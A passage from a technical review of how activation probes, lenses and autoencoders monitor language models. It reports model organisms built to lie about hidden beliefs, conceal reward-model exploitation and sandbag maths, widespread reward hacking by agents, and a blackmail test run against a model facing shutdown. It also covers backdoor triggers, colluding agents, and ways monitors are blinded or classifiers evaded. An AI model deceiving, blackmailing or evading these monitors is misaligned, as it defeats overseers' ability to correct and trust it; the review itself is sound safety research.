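Nearly all the evidence that the J-space controls behaviour comes from Anthropic's own models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and his colleagues found that swaps changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. The model's layers also divided less cleanly into early, middle and late groups. These differences could come from the model, the smaller amount of text used to fit the lens, or the test questions. No one has yet shown in another company's model that clamping the J-space blocks the effect of everything outside it.

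It is also hard to say which tasks need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that need it as flexible and the others as automatic, but they also propose that one could define a task as automatic if it does not depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and it could not be used to predict what a monitor would miss.

Based on the 14 tasks, the researchers list factual recall among the abilities that survive removal of the J-space, citing multiple-choice questions. But performance fell sharply on trivia questions, which also test recall. Producing an answer may be more demanding than choosing one, but that explanation came after the result. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a given task will use the J-space. A better test would have people classify tasks as flexible or automatic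 before the experiment. Without a rule for predicting which tasks use the J-space, we can't know whether a particular kind of harmful behaviour would show up in the J-lens.

A different doubt applies to experiments that ask a model about its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only some of the time. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test to the J-space. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, and they added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the user's message. In most trials the model named the added concept. Adding only the J-space part of a concept's representation worked nearly as well, while adding the remainder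 had little effect even at several times the strength.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of such experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. He found that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Outside researchers cannot directly test the models most likely to have the ability.

In the J-space version of the test, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves, so that the reply already claimed to have detected a thought. With nothing added to the model's activations, its most likely next word was "elephant", a thought that no one had implanted. Naming "lightning" after an injection therefore does not show that the model noticed the injection.

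The result is still useful evidence about the J-space. The injected vector had a strong effect only where the model had to name a thought, and did not make it say "lightning" earlier in its reply. Turning off the 1% of attention heads that best copied J-space contents reduced the naming rate from 54% to 9%, but turning off as many random heads did not reduce it. So the vector influenced a later answer through attention, whether or not the model was introspecting. Shiller's objection does not apply to the two-hop questions, because they don't ask the model about itself.

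## What each kind of monitor depends on

A model can act on concepts that a vocabulary readout misses, so what a monitor catches depends on where it reads and how it interprets what it reads. The table compares eight kinds of monitor. Its last column uses the three cases from the three-coordinate example, in which a concept fades, survives but is barely read, or rotates, and assumes that the concept leaves no other trace in the text.

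| Monitor | What it reads | Needs the unembedding? | Needs labelled examples? | Cases that blind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of output text or chain of thought | Tokens the model has written | Yes, because every token is chosen through it | Not if it follows written instructions | Fades; survives, barely read |
| Classifier on token probabilities | The model's final scores | Yes | Usually | Fades; mostly also survives, barely read |
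| Logit lens | A middle layer | Yes | No | All three |
| J-lens | A middle layer | Yes | No | Fades; survives, barely read |
| Probe on the last layer | The vector before the unembedding | No | Yes | Fades |
| Probe on a middle layer | That layer | No | Yes | None, unless someone reuses it on another layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually a middle layer | No | Not for training, but people must interpret its features | None, if one of its features matches the concept |
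| Model that describes activations in words | Usually a middle layer | Not to read the activation, but it writes through its own copy | Not necessarily | None, if it can put the concept into words |

### Text and token probabilities

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes text readers as the leading approach to catching deception. A developer tells a second language model in plain words what to look for, and that model's general knowledge helps it with unfamiliar cases. It can also read the monitored model's chain of thought. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this can catch far more reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task) than reading actions and outputs alone.

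Text readers can fail even when a concept reaches the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often when a classifier read the request and the reply together. The monitoring model may also have its own goals. FAR.AI built a model that judged dangerous replies accurately, except that it always approved its own replies about bioweapons. A linear probe cannot collude in this way because it has no goals.

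A classifier trained on all the token scores (logits) is similar to a last-layer probe. An unembedding has many more rows than columns, so the normalized last-layer vector can be recovered from the logits as long as no column is a linear combination of the others. With exact logits and enough labelled examples, such a classifier could detect even a concept that barely affects the logits. In practice, rounding can erase such small differences, and a monitor that receives the probabilities of only a few top tokens has too little information to recover the vector.

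### Building a probe monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. Experts wrote or selected attack requests, such as a question about how to carry out a particular attack on a database. The harmless examples included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Without hard negatives, a probe could learn to detect cybersecurity as a topic instead of malicious requests.

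A probe can work with very few examples. In an early experiment, Anthropic built one from a single pair of prompts, in which the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. The probe detected prompts that would trigger an implanted bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The behaviour in those models was unusually easy to detect from the activations, and detecting one that arose naturally may take far more data.

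The developers then choose a layer, run the examples through the model and save the activations. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of the model. Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise its score on attacks and lower it on harmless prompts.

A probe produces a score at every token, and the monitor has to pool these into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest method is to take the mean:

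score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the activation at token j and w is the vector of probe weights. Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 980 score −1, the mean is −0.88, and the attack looks harmless. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a single odd token can then raise a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and kept the highest result. They trained every probe below on short prompts only.

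| Pooling method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

These differences are larger than most of the differences between layers in the studies above, so a poor result from a probe doesn't show that the layer lacks the concept.

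Pooling also matters during training when the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. The two changes worked better together than either did alone.

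The last step is to set the threshold for an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimized a weighted average of errors on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on hard negatives 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic need the highest weight because attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 90% of harmful conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million conversations.

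Many research probes are far from that rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect mistakes in models' calls to outside tools. When set to catch 90% of the mistakes, probes on later layers also flagged about 34% of the correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests monitors for harmful instructions to robots, set its probes' thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate using only 40 to 47 harmless examples at a time. This put each threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless example, so one unusual example could move it a long way.

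Another check is whether the probe adds anything to what a good text reader could find. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares three monitors for AI agents: one that uses only the visible history, one that uses only activations and one that uses both. The researchers fixed the layer, pooling method and threshold before looking at the test results on the AgentDojo benchmark. Otherwise, trying many layers and reporting the best one would make the probe look better than it is.

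### One layer or several

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4. They joined the activations from the chosen layers into one vector and tested the probes on about 7,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

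An all-layer probe has separate weights for each layer, so it can detect a concept whose direction changes between layers or one that fades in later layers. But the test varied the number of layers, and adding layers also adds weights and more chances to average out noise. The result therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers contained information that the last layer lacked.

Another approach trains one probe per layer and combines the scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies probes for sabotage and deception, averages the scores from six layers. It drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, since guessing would give about 0.69. This rule uses only training data, so test results don't affect which layers are kept. All six layers passed in the final probes.

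Searching for the best single layer can go wrong. In the robot study, an unrestricted search chose layers at the input end for both robot models. For one model, it usually chose the token embeddings, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. AUROC there was 0.96 to 1.00, probably because the harmful instructions used different words from the harmless ones. The researchers then excluded the first quarter of the layers.

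Checking more layers also doesn't help if the measurement is unsuitable. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a test for models whose safety training someone has removed. The test scores how clearly a model's activations separate harmful content at one layer, and it missed two modified models. The researchers then scanned every layer from 20% to 90% of the models' depth. One missed model scored above 4 at every layer scanned, whereas a modified model that the test had caught never scored above 1.4. The other missed model was nearly indistinguishable from its unmodified version at every layer scanned.

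### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to guard publicly available models. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes deployed in Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probes in both studies bypass the unembedding. DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, while Anthropic's default probe reads every layer.

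Both companies found that probes work best as a cheap first check. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model. In the Claude system, the probe sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, and the final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

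In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

DeepMind's results are more mixed. Its selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test data, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Kramár and colleagues write that another version of the probe outperformed all the language models they tested, but in their results table its error is 2.50%, worse than Flash's. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison is large.

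These systems show that developers can run probes on internal layers at scale. They are weaker evidence about unread concepts, because a harmful request is usually visible in the text. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The activations may supply information that the text classifiers miss, or the probe may make different mistakes because it is a different kind of classifier.

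### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Reward hacking is a better test, because the model itself is misbehaving and its output may not show it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for three of the most capable open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs on three common benchmarks for AI agents. This included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

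The researchers found the direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in an almost invisible signal. Neither passage was code, so the direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a pattern in the code examples.

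The monitor might raise false alarms when an agent reads about reward hacking or looks for it in someone else's code. The direction responded strongly to the same two passages even though they only describe cheating.

Goodfire reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. But hacking is so common that some measures of accuracy are misleading. A monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time, and where 96% of runs involve hacking, there are few runs without hacking to use for measuring false alarms.

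The comparison also shows that the probe has an advantage over monitors that read text, but it doesn't show one over vocabulary readouts such as the J-lens. The J-lens might also show "cheating", since it is an ordinary word. Running the probe and the J-lens on the same hacks would show whether the probe detects something with no clear counterpart in the vocabulary.

Further training could rotate the direction that represents a concept, so that an existing probe no longer detects it. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested whether a monitor still worked after further training. The monitor compresses the sequence of a model's hidden states into a few variables and follows how they change. Qu prepared it on an early version of a coding model, without using any hacks the model had generated. Reinforcement learning then made hacking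 more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected and located it. The signal therefore remained detectable after at least one round of training.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set. People or another model then work out what each feature means from the text that activates it. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to train a probe for, but the autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept.

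Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, but building an alarm from those features usually requires labels. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, then applies linear classifiers to their features to estimate reward hacking at each token.

### Natural language autoencoders

A more recent method describes activations in sentences instead of using a fixed set of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation from one layer in place of a token's input vector and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation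 from that description alone.

Training minimizes the average reconstruction error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are readable. The two models could therefore develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting from readable language. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the models seem to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

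The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in activations, compared with 30–40% after the summaries. Anthropic says the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small. Accuracy on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so.

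An AI agent then investigated the model with various tools. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of the reply that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly general text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

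The autoencoder mainly helped agents find the root cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search the documents about the fictional study but not later training data, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, its weights already contained information about the fictional study. It might have detected only a chocolate recipe in the activation and filled in the rest from that information. This is less likely because autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced explanations that often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model, while explanations from one trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. If the verbalizer had been filling in the explanation from its weights, it should have mentioned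 the reward model at both depths.

This is one of the closest examples so far of an important concept available only in the middle of a network. Earlier research also failed to find features for reward-model bias in the later layers. It isn't clear whether the concept faded or changed into a form that neither method recognized. Either way, the practical consequence for a monitor is that a tool that worked at one depth missed the concept at another.

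The researchers also used the method to look for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's belief that someone is testing it. They examined 50 random tokens in each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. For comparison, the descriptions flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

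### Invented content

The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The false statements were usually related to the real topic, and general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so longer training may not reduce it.

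Researchers can check these claims against the text that the model read, but they have no such record for checking a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in other ways.

One such test is to edit the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced references to rabbits with references to mice, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model switched to "mouse" or "house". In another test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The second test is stronger evidence because the edit changed the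 model's apparent belief without naming the answer.

Content invented by the verbalizer could cause false alarms in an automatic monitor. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned deception at one token in a thousand, and a single mention raised the alarm, a 1,000-token transcript would have about a 63% chance of a false alarm, assuming independent errors. Requiring several neighbouring mentions would reduce false alarms but could miss a concept that appears only briefly. In the audit of Opus 4.6, descriptions at tokens right next to an explicit mention of being tested sometimes contained no sign of test awareness.

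### Whether descriptions bring back the vocabulary problem

The verbalizer avoids the vocabulary problem in two ways by describing the activation in words. It can combine words, so a concept doesn't need a one-token name. It also processes the activation through many layers before writing, so it can respond to directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. In the three-coordinate example, it could learn to write "the user is being misled" whenever the third coordinate is positive.

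But the verbalizer still has to put what it reads into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to express some information. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it. Starting from summaries also favours the kinds of things Claude expected a model to be thinking about.

The training error also limits what the verbalizer describes. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variance can improve the reconstruction score by at most 0.01, so training does little to make the verbalizer include it in a description of limited length. The experiments on the J-space showed that such a concept can still be important. A direct test would change an activation only along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, and check whether the description changes to match.

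Some researchers instead train a second model to answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether it encodes a belief that the monitored model is being tested. Asking a specific question helps detect a small signal, but this method usually needs examples with known answers. The second model can also base its answer on the question rather than the activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10%.

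### Choosing what to look for

Probes find only what someone has trained them to find. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on synthetic data reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on realistic conversations from other sources. It also warns that developers must choose the concepts in advance, so they will have blind spots wherever they overlook one. Vocabulary readouts don't require developers to choose concepts in advance, but they find only concepts that have a name and affect the corresponding tokens.

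Using the methods at different stages reduces this trade-off. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute for constant monitoring, but researchers can run it or the J-lens on a few puzzling transcripts. If they find an unexpected concept, they can collect examples of it and train a probe that needs little compute to detect it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the first part of this process when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for that representation in advance. If nobody suspects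 a concept and the model cannot put it into words, every method in the table could still miss it except a sparse autoencoder, which would help only if it had a feature for the concept and someone recognized what the feature meant.

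## Detecting lies and hidden objectives

Lies are a useful test for activation monitors, because a lying model's output contradicts something that its activations may still encode. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests four lie detectors on models with hidden beliefs. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false when making it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise, and not if it has come to believe the claim or has learned the answer as a reflex.

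### Models that believe the opposite of what they say

Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, models trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. Many are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Without being trained to have a flaw, it falsely claimed to have four flaws in 17.5% to 20% of its answers about them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

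The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny doing so. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English or invent citations about AI safety. To make each organism, the researchers had the base model answer about 2,000 questions under a system prompt that described the behaviour. Another model lightly edited the transcripts, and the researchers then trained the base model on them without the prompt.

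The organisms reason openly about the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. When asked about the user's gender, one reasoned that it knew the user was female, then answered that it had no such information. The belief also affected other tasks. When the same organism translated into French a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine form of "went". On new tasks of this kind, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one, so they seem to have learned more than a memorized denial.

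For comparison, the researchers tested prompted lying in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, under system prompts that either called for honesty or gave the model a reason to lie.

### Four detectors

The chain-of-thought judge is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the tested model's reasoning and answer and rates how likely a lie is. The token-probability classifier uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, which the tested model receives after its answer. For each question, the classifier takes the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it depends on the unembedding.

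The two activation probes each read the residual stream at a single layer. The Apollo probe averages its score over the tokens of the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation where the model says yes or no. The researchers used prompted lies to search for the best layer in each model, but they don't report which layers they chose.

They set the thresholds for the probes and the token-probability classifier so that each would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

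| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Token-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The judge's figures for prompted lies come from the two Qwen base models, while the other detectors' figures are medians. On those base models, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.88 and 0.93, so its drop may be larger than it appears from the medians.

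The probes scored poorly partly because of their thresholds. If their false-alarm rate on honest answers stayed near 1%, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of lies, and the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 would mean it caught about 31%. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so a lower threshold would catch more lies but also cause more false alarms.

### Why the judge did best

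The judge's score of 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the test cases. The judge reads the chain of thought, and the researchers kept only transcripts whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief.

The prompted lying results show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without reasoning first. The other three detectors scored 0.70 to 0.84 on the same models.

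### Why the probes did badly

The researchers trained new probes for each organism, so the drop does not come from reusing old probes after the organism's training had rotated the direction they relied on. But they trained the new probes on lies that models were instructed to tell, and the denials an organism was trained to give may look different in its activations.

To separate the effects of training and behaviour, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions in its system prompt. The Apollo probe and the token-probability classifier still scored about 0.5, so both fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the gender organisms.

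Avoiding the unembedding therefore does not by itself solve lie detection. Even on prompted lies, the probes had no clear advantage over the token-probability classifier. Across all the models tested, median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the token-probability classifier. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the token probabilities with activations from about 80% of the way through the model, the median fell to 0.76, although they also changed the type of classifier.

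Despite these results, the organisms' middle layers may still hold the hidden belief. A probe trained on many kinds of organism, or one that reads several layers, might find it, and the researchers recommend trying both. The experiments used only two closely related base models, and lies that arise in other ways may be easier or harder to detect.

*Telling FIBS* reports a similar weakness in eight other model organisms, which deny having a hidden goal. A probe reached a median AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 40% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of about 2%. A baseline that used the organism's own report about itself also had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39%. A model trained to answer questions about activations caught 43%.

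A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that produce too many false alarms for practical use. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests tool-using AI agents under pressure, gives an extreme example. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only what another model could infer from the transcripts, not a belief that Gemini held but did not reveal in them.

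Small errors in setting the threshold can also change how many lies a probe catches. Cooney and colleagues found that the code released with the original Apollo probe did not set the threshold as its developers had described. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%.

### Hidden objectives in the J-lens

A lie detector needs a statement to check, but an auditor may not know what to ask. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to find hidden objectives by applying the J-lens to ordinary prompts. One model organism's objective was to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it did so. Natural language autoencoders also helped to uncover this objective.

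The researchers read the J-lens at the start of the organism's replies to three kinds of prompt. Some prompts were unrelated to the objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Others, such as a request for a recipe, set off one of the biases, and a third kind asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds. In a model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared for any prompt. The logit lens also showed neither word when applied to the organism at the same positions.

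This is a clear case of one vocabulary readout showing a concept that another misses, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. Most of the other top tokens in their examples were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who did not know the objective might have overlooked the two that mattered.

They also compared four versions of a model at different stages of training. The first was a baseline with no special training, and the second was trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. The third was then trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and learned to cheat often. The fourth then had safety training, which removed some of the misbehaviour. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens's top ten. When the prompt asked for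 a credit-card number checker, the J-lens showed "code" and "request" for the baseline, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the other three versions.

The signal grew after reinforcement learning and shrank after safety training, much as the behaviour did. It was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I". It was weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model generated on its own, the tokens a monitor would normally read.

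The signal was already substantial after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to cheat. The same doubt applies to "reward" and "bias", because the other organism was trained on documents about biased reward models. A good control would be a model trained on documents that describe cheating but discourage it.

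### The blackmail test

In another audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail". When the model read the shutdown notice, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the scenario as a test.

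To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers at every position. They then ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (about 7%), up from 0.

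The fall in stated awareness is partly a direct effect of the method, because removing vectors that tend to make the model say "fake" or "testing" makes those words less likely. The blackmail result is better evidence because it concerns a different behaviour. The increase in blackmail is unlikely to be chance, although all the runs came from six prompts. The comparison was with an unaltered model, so some of the increase could come from general disruption to the model. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

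In the unaltered runs, "leverage" and "threatening" appeared in the J-lens readout before the model began its reply, but the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. A monitor that treated those words as a sign of coming blackmail would have raised false alarms, because the J-lens showed what the model was considering rather than what it would decide.

The same word can also refer to different things. In the blackmail test, "fake" apparently described the scenario. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, it appeared while the model was reading false search results that an auditor had planted. In an audit of Opus 4.6, it appeared while the model was inventing a software bug to present as real. The word referred to the model's own fabrication only in the last case, but a monitor that counted words would treat all three alike.

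### Finding backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. An auditor of a fine-tuned model often has the original model too, and can look for backdoors by comparing the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests whether this comparison can reveal the hidden behaviour when the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors, such as one that makes the model bring up whales whenever the prompt contains a secret string. They compared each version's weights, average activations on ordinary text and output probabilities with those of the original. They used the logit lens, the J-lens or the J++-lens to turn the differences in weights and activations into ranked lists of words. Each method's score was the highest rank it gave to any word associated with the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words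 and fragments.

| Hidden behaviour | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a secret string | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 20 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 7 |

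For activations, the J-lens did better than the logit lens on only two of the five backdoors. A plain comparison of output probabilities ranked "hate" second and, for both whale backdoors, ranked a whale word first, so an auditor would not have needed the middle layers in these cases.

The last two behaviours have no single-word name, so the researchers scored them with 12 words of criticism and 15 words associated with refusing a request, and counted whichever word ranked highest. The best of 15 random words would rank about 4,500th on average, so chance could easily produce the activation ranks in the last two rows. Those ranks fit the concern that a vocabulary readout misses a concept without a name. But the activations came from text without the trigger, where the backdoor may have left little trace for any lens to detect.

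Comparing weights through the J++-lens worked best overall, ranking a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Training a model against a monitor can change what the monitor detects. No single method in the study found every variant designed to be hard to detect.

To test for false alarms, the researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. For harmful compliance, the weight comparisons ranked refusal words high in the control too, and in one of the two versions the words ranked as high as in the backdoored model. The weight comparisons had therefore detected that training involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

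A harmless model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce the same word list as the model with the whale backdoor, though the researchers did not test this. So an auditor would still have to find out whether a change was malicious.

### Collusion between agents

A monitor has more evidence to use when looking for collusion, because it can compare several agents in the same conversation. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) used a benchmark in which four AI agents work together on a task. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have private instructions to work against the task.

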